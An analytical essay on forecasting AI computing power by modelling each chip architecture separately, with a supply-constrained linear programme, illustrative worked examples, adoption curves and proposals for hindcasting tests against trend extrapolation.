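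Large buyers also reduce the risk that models will outgrow the chip, because they can design the two together. OpenAI knows more about its next model than any outside chip company. Tan said Jalapeño runs leading models at half the cost of a GPU, although Broadcom sells the chip and has an incentive to praise it. Broadcom expects OpenAI to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño in 2027. A forecaster could learn a lot about the next two years by following the plans of perhaps ten companies.

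Shortages of GPUs also push customers towards alternatives. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Emberson and Sevilla (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, at about 10-fold a year compared with three- to fourfold, according to Epoch AI's summary of their work. A company that can't get enough GPUs may accept chips with awkward software if they are available now. But the alternatives run out as well. In April 2026, Amazon had nearly sold out of Trainium2 capacity, and customers had already reserved much of Trainium4, which was not due until 2027.

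A rival chip can improve price-performance without anyone installing it. SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips because it could threaten to buy TPUs instead. A 30% discount gives the buyer 43% more performance per dollar, equal to nearly eleven months of progress at the recent rate. That gain is far larger than the 7% by which Trainium2 and the TPU v6e raised the market average, though it applies to only one company. A forecast built separately for each architecture could easily miss the rival chip's effect, because the gain would appear in the GPU's price.

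A new chip design reaches a large market fastest when the dominant company adopts it, as Nvidia did with Groq's. Nvidia now backs Groq's technology with its software, sales force and supply contracts, and the customers who moved to Blackwell within a year can order it alongside their GPUs. If Huang is right that a quarter of the data-centre capacity used for coding will go to these chips, they could spread much faster than TPUs did.

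That wouldn't necessarily raise the world's total output. Suppose a tenth of spending moved from GPUs to systems that responded several times faster but produced half as many tokens per dollar. Average output per dollar would fall by 5% under the dilution formula, even though the buyers got the speed they wanted.

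## Building and testing a forecast by architecture

One calculation can combine the speed of each kind of chip, the parts it needs and the supply of those parts. Shafiq and Biewer have proposed forecasting each architecture separately but have not published a model. The calculation below is therefore only an illustration, and its worked example uses invented round numbers.

### A model with limited supplies

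For each architecture a, let N_a be the number of chips made in a year and p_a the useful performance of one chip. Let r_ak be the amount of resource k that each chip needs, and S_k the year's supply of that resource. Then:

total useful computing power = Σ N_a × p_a

subject to Σ N_a × r_ak ≤ S_k for every resource k

The forecaster looks for the number of each type of chip that gives the most total compute without using more of any resource than exists. This is a linear programme, which a spreadsheet can solve.

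The forecaster has to choose a workload before filling in p_a, because the choice can greatly change the answer. Nvidia's GB300 has 288 GB of HBM, about twice the H200's 141 GB, so if HBM supply limits production, suppliers can equip only about half as many GB300s as H200s. Replacing H200s with GB300s would then multiply total peak 8-bit performance by about 1.2, but total inference capacity, as measured by Epoch AI's index, by nearly four.

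With only one architecture, the forecaster can find the binding constraint by dividing the supply of each resource by the amount one chip needs. The binding constraint is the resource that allows the fewest chips. With several architectures, the easiest check is to raise the supply of each resource by 1% in turn and solve again. The total rises only if that resource is limiting it.

Epoch AI already estimates many of the inputs for wafers, packaging and HBM, though not for power. For wafers, it uses this formula:

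wafers needed = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

Between 50% and 85% of dies made on the most advanced processes usually work. Raising that share from 50% to 85% would yield 70% more chips from the same wafers, with no change in the chip's specifications.

The estimates also suggest that the binding constraint can change within a year. The four largest US designers used 98–99% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity around the start of 2025, but only 83–86% from the second quarter onwards. By the last quarter they were using 97% of the world's HBM. The estimates for single quarters are uncertain, though. For early 2025, many of Epoch AI's simulations showed the designers using more packaging than TSMC could supply, so some of the inputs must be slightly wrong.

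### Two architectures and three resources

Suppose a GPU competes with one of two possible rivals. One rival does as much useful work as the GPU but needs no HBM or advanced packaging. The other is twice as fast as the GPU but needs more of everything.

| | GPU | Rival without HBM | Faster rival with HBM | Supply for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful performance | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| HBM | 200 GB | none | 360 GB | 2 billion GB |
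| Packaging | 1 slot | none | 1.5 slots | 12 million slots |
| Power | 2 kW | 2.5 kW | 3 kW | 30 GW |

If companies make only GPUs, there is enough HBM for 10 million, enough packaging for 12 million and enough power for 15 million. HBM therefore limits production to 10 million GPUs, which provide 10 million units of computing power.

The rival chip without HBM raises total compute by 40%, even though it is no faster than a GPU and uses more power. Companies can still make 10 million GPUs, which draw 20 gigawatts, and the remaining 10 gigawatts can run 4 million of the rival chips.

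The faster rival adds much less because it draws on the same limited supply of HBM as the GPU. Each chip is twice as fast as the GPU but needs 1.8 times as much HBM, so there is enough for only 5.6 million chips. These provide 11.1 million units, which raises the total by only 11%.

Even the rival chip without HBM adds no compute if power is scarce. With 18 gigawatts instead of 30, companies can run 9 million GPUs, and replacing any of them with the rival chip would lower total compute.

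Suppose total computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year and was 4 million units the year before. A single trend line would forecast 10 million units in every case.

| Case | GPUs made | Rivals made | Total | Error of the trend forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival without HBM, 30 GW | 10 million | 4 million | 14 million | 29% too low |
| Faster rival with HBM, 30 GW | none | 5.6 million | 11.1 million | 10% too low |
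| Rival without HBM, 18 GW | 9 million | none | 9 million | 11% too high |

The trend does fairly well here, missing by at most about four months of growth, which is far short of a step-change. For the total to jump by three years of growth, companies would have to get about 156 million units from the same 30 gigawatts, so the new chip would have to do ten times as much useful work per kilowatt as the GPU.

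A trend in the speed of individual chips would do worse, because it would show a doubling for the faster rival and no progress for the rival without HBM, even though the latter adds almost four times as much to the total.

The new chip also changes which supply a forecaster most needs to track, from HBM to power. With GPUs alone, 1% more HBM raises the total by 1%, and more power has no effect. Once companies can make the rival chip, which needs no HBM, 1% more HBM raises the total by only 0.14%, while 1% more power raises it by 0.86%.

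### Gates

A gate is the uncertain date when engineers or manufacturers remove a bottleneck, changing r_ak or p_a. For example, a new way of compressing data might halve the HBM that each GPU needs. In the example with GPUs alone, this would raise the HBM limit from 10 million GPUs to 20 million, but packaging would limit production to 12 million, so the gain would be 20% instead of 100%. The model can therefore estimate how much a breakthrough would add before another constraint sets the limit, which a list of bottlenecks can't do.

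The forecaster gives each gate a probability of opening by each year, then runs the model many times with different opening dates. Epoch AI did something similar with physical limits in its 2022 projection of GPU performance, but those limits slowed progress, whereas opening a gate usually raises the forecast.

Suppose a factory has a 30% chance of being able to make the rival without HBM in volume by the forecast year. The forecast is then a 70% chance of 10 million units and a 30% chance of 14 million. The forecaster should publish both outcomes with their probabilities, not just the average of 11.2 million.

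If a chip has to pass several gates, the forecaster also needs to know whether they are related. If two gates each have a 50% chance of opening, the chip has a 25% chance of passing both when they are independent, but a 50% chance when the same advance would open both.

Gates are easier to update than a general jump rate because each one refers to a particular obstacle. A forecaster can revise a gate's probability when a factory reports a success or a delay.

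### Adding adoption

The model so far assumes that customers buy whatever gives the largest total. To allow for slower adoption, a forecaster could use Norton and Bass's 1987 model, from *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*. Shi and Chumnumpan, in *Modelling Market Dynamics of Multi-Brand and Multi-Generational Products*, call it the most cited and tested model of its kind.

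It starts with an S-shaped curve for the share of potential customers who have adopted a product t years after its release:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(u+v)t)) ÷ (1 + (v/u) × e^(−(u+v)t))

Here u is the tendency to buy without being influenced by other customers, and v is the tendency to imitate them. If a second generation arrives τ years after the first, the numbers in use are:

first generation = F₁(t) × m₁ × (1 − F₂(t − τ))

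second generation = F₂(t − τ) × (m₂ + F₁(t) × m₁)

m₁ is the market for the first generation, and m₂ is the extra market that only the second can reach. The second generation attracts new customers and also takes customers from the first. Adding the two equations gives F₁m₁ + F₂m₂, so switching between generations doesn't change the number of products in use, and it changes total computing power only if the two products perform differently.

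Gradual adoption can spread a jump in computing power over several years. Suppose customers would eventually buy 10 million of the rival without HBM each year, with u at 0.03 and v at 0.4. As a simple approximation, let F be the share of that demand reached so far, and keep the other supplies fixed. Customers would buy about 360,000 chips in the first year, 1.6 million in the third and 3.5 million in the fifth. The gain in total computing power in those years would be 4%, 16% and 35%. Supply would not limit sales until the sixth year, so the 40% jump would appear as about 6% of extra growth a year.

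Choosing u and v is difficult before the chip has a sales record. TPUs took about eleven years to reach a fifth of the market, while Blackwell made up most of it within a year.

The equations also don't fit AI chips perfectly. *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* points out that the original model doesn't separate owners who upgrade from buyers who skip the old generation. An owner who upgrades may retire an old chip, while a new buyer only adds a new one. Data centres also run old and new chips side by side for years, and some new designs, such as Groq's, work alongside GPUs instead of replacing them.

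The release date is also partly a business decision. *Timing, diffusion, and substitution of successive generations of technological innovations* (Mahajan and Muller, 1996) studied IBM mainframes and concluded that a company should release a new generation either as soon as it is ready or much later, when the previous one has matured. A new chip architecture could therefore be technically ready years before customers can buy it.

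### What the extra detail costs

A trend line needs only two numbers, but the model needs 57 if it covers three resources and the six kinds of chip that Shafiq and Biewer list, with one gate for each chip. These are six performance figures, 18 resource requirements, three supplies, a date and an effect for each of the six gates, and 18 numbers for adoption. The total excludes estimates of how any of these numbers will change.

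Small errors can matter a lot. If the HBM supply in the example turned out to be 25% larger, companies could make 12 million GPUs and have enough power left for only 2.4 million of the rival chips, which don't use HBM. The rival would then add 20% instead of 40%.

Forecasters also have to decide how much experience with one architecture lowers the cost of another. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, found that this choice can change cost forecasts substantially even if the learning rate stays the same. Suppose a company has made 10,000 chips of a new design, other companies have made a million GPUs, and costs fall 20% each time cumulative production doubles. Making another 90,000 chips cuts the company's costs by about 52% if it learns only from its own design, but by about 3% if all the chips share one learning curve. Separate forecasts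 assume little shared learning, while a single trend assumes a great deal. Both assumptions are probably wrong for chips designed with the same tools and made in the same factories.

Companies may also fail to choose the best mix. Trutnevyte (2016), in *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, compared Britain's electricity system from 1990 to 2014 with what a model would have built at the lowest cost. Even when the model was given the actual costs and demand, the real system cost 9–23% more. Forecasters should therefore treat the largest possible total as a ceiling. In the example of the rival chip without HBM, a total within 20% of the maximum could include anywhere from 1.2 million to 12 million of the new chips, so the model predicts the total much more precisely than it predicts which design will win.

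Gate dates would often come from experts, whose forecasting record is poor. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that experts are often seriously overconfident about the future cost and performance of technologies. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) found that statistical models predicted the 2019 costs of energy technologies better than experts did, but that nearly all forecasts of both kinds underestimated progress. A compute forecast could therefore miss some advances even if it used both trends and gates.

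Experts may be more useful for judging whether a gate will open at all. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that events predicted by experts were the most likely to happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The experts may have done better partly because they chose safer events to predict.

Asking experts easier questions may also help. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate a technology's complexity and need for customisation, and researchers then use the record of similar technologies to estimate how fast its costs will fall. For wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. A chip forecaster could similarly ask engineers whether a design needs a new factory process,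 then look up how long such processes have taken, though nobody seems to have compiled that record for AI chips.

The model could also predict many jumps that never come. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. According to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel judged fewer than half of the predictions good and timely. An article in New Energy World describes a similar problem with British energy scenarios, which relied on breakthroughs in transport and heating that didn't arrive and overlooked ordinary measures such as insulation. Computing may be somewhat easier to predict, since Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than most.

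### A fair test

Hindcasting, which Farmer and Lafond used for cost trends, would be the best way to settle the argument. A tester would choose several past dates, such as the ends of 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2022, and remove everything published after each date. Forecasters would then use a GPU trend, a long trend across technologies and an architecture model to predict the same outcomes one, three and five years ahead.

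The tester should choose the outcomes before the test and include total peak arithmetic, output on a stated workload and performance per dollar, because a method could predict one well and another badly. The test dates should also include periods without jumps, or the test would favour whichever method predicts the most jumps.

Hindsight is the biggest danger for the architecture model. Someone who builds a 2014 version today knows that Google was about to install TPUs and that Nvidia would add tensor cores. To limit hindsight, the tester could include every design that a company had announced by each date, even those that failed, and set the gate probabilities by a written rule.

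Hindsight can also enter a test through data on future supplies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* assumed that forecasters knew future production, which gave forecasts based on Wright's law information that nobody would have had at the time. An architecture model should have to forecast HBM supply instead of using the actual figures.

The test should also include two simpler methods. The first assumes no change, or that the most recent growth rate continues. In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) found that S-curves mostly did about as well as ARIMA, a standard method that predicts a series from its own recent values, but made far larger errors on a minority of emerging technologies, so they concluded that ARIMA was preferable. The second is a constrained model that includes only GPUs. If it did as well as the full model, the benefit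 would come from tracking supplies, not from separating the architectures.

Each method should give probabilities, so that the tester can penalise both overconfidence and vagueness. For yes-or-no events, the tester could use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't); lower is better. For quantities, the tester could use the logarithm of the probability density the forecast gave to the actual value.

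Suppose the GPU trend gives a 10% chance of a jump in each period, the architecture model gives 30%, and 30% is correct. The expected Brier scores are 0.25 for the trend and 0.21 for the architecture model. Luck could easily hide such a small difference. The average difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 84 independent periods, but the twenty years since 2006 contain only four separate five-year periods. Overlapping periods would add forecasts but much less information, because one surprise would affect many of them. A convincing test would have to include many other technologies, or many outcomes that don't all depend on the same events.

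The results could support any of the three views:

| View | Results that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate from GPUs | It scores best even in periods when a new architecture arrived, and its ranges contain the outcome as often as they should |
| Extrapolate the long trend | It scores best five or more years ahead, especially when GPU progress changes pace |
| Model each architecture | It gains more in periods with jumps than it loses in quiet ones, beats the GPU-only constrained model, and gates given a 30% chance open about 30% of the time |

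The architecture model might predict the speed of answers for a single user better than a trend does, but be no better at predicting total arithmetic.

### The closest tests so far

Nobody appears to have run this comparison on AI chips. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) comes closest, with a test of a model called Step And Wait (SAW). In SAW, a technology's performance stays flat for a while and then jumps. The model predicts the size of each jump and the wait before it from the technology's own history and the histories of other technologies. Sood and colleagues tried it on 25 technologies in six markets, including computer memory, monitors and car batteries, and held back the last five years of data to test its predictions.

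The table gives the median error on a logarithmic scale. The right-hand column is for versions that also used information such as a technology's age and number of competitors.

| Model | History only | With extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change for five years | 0.24 | |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Exponential trend | 0.45 | 0.30 |

SAW did best, which supports modelling jumps. With the extra information, its typical error was about 14%, compared with 35% for the exponential trend. But when the models used only history, the forecast of no change came second, so much of SAW's success may have come from correctly predicting no change. SAW had no error on five technologies, probably because they didn't improve during those years.

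SAW also did less well on computer memory, the market closest to AI chips. It was more accurate than the exponential trend on magnetic and optical storage but less accurate on the other three technologies, including semiconductor memory, where its error was 0.86 and the trend's was 0.78. Sood and colleagues found that technologies with more competitors improved in smaller steps, with longer waits between them. If that holds for AI chips, a market with many rival designs might produce fewer large jumps, contrary to what Shafiq and Biewer expect.

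The test used only one cut-off date and scored single predictions instead of probabilities. SAW also doesn't model what causes a jump, so it can't show whether tracking bottlenecks helps.

Supercomputing offers a single case in which experts did study the bottlenecks. In 2008, the US defence research agency DARPA asked whether a machine could reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2015. *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (Kogge and Dally, 2022) compares the resulting study with Frontier, the machine that reached that speed in 2022. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which runs Frontier, the experts agreed in 2008 that the goal was out of reach unless the technology changed course. Engineers later reached that speed with more energy-efficient processors and some lucky advances, after several false starts.

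The experts were right about 2015, but extrapolating a simple trend would have given the same answer. The fastest machine in 2008 had just passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the goal required a thousandfold gain, or 2.7-fold growth a year for seven years. The combined speed of the TOP500 list had been growing about 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take nearly 12 years and arrive in about 2020, two years too early. The study was more useful for explaining what engineers would have to fix than for improving on the date from the trend.

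Forecasters could avoid hindsight by publishing probabilities now from all three methods for the end of 2028 and the end of 2031, along with the data and rules behind them. The 2028 results would mostly test product roadmaps, while the 2031 results would better test whether anyone can predict a new architecture.
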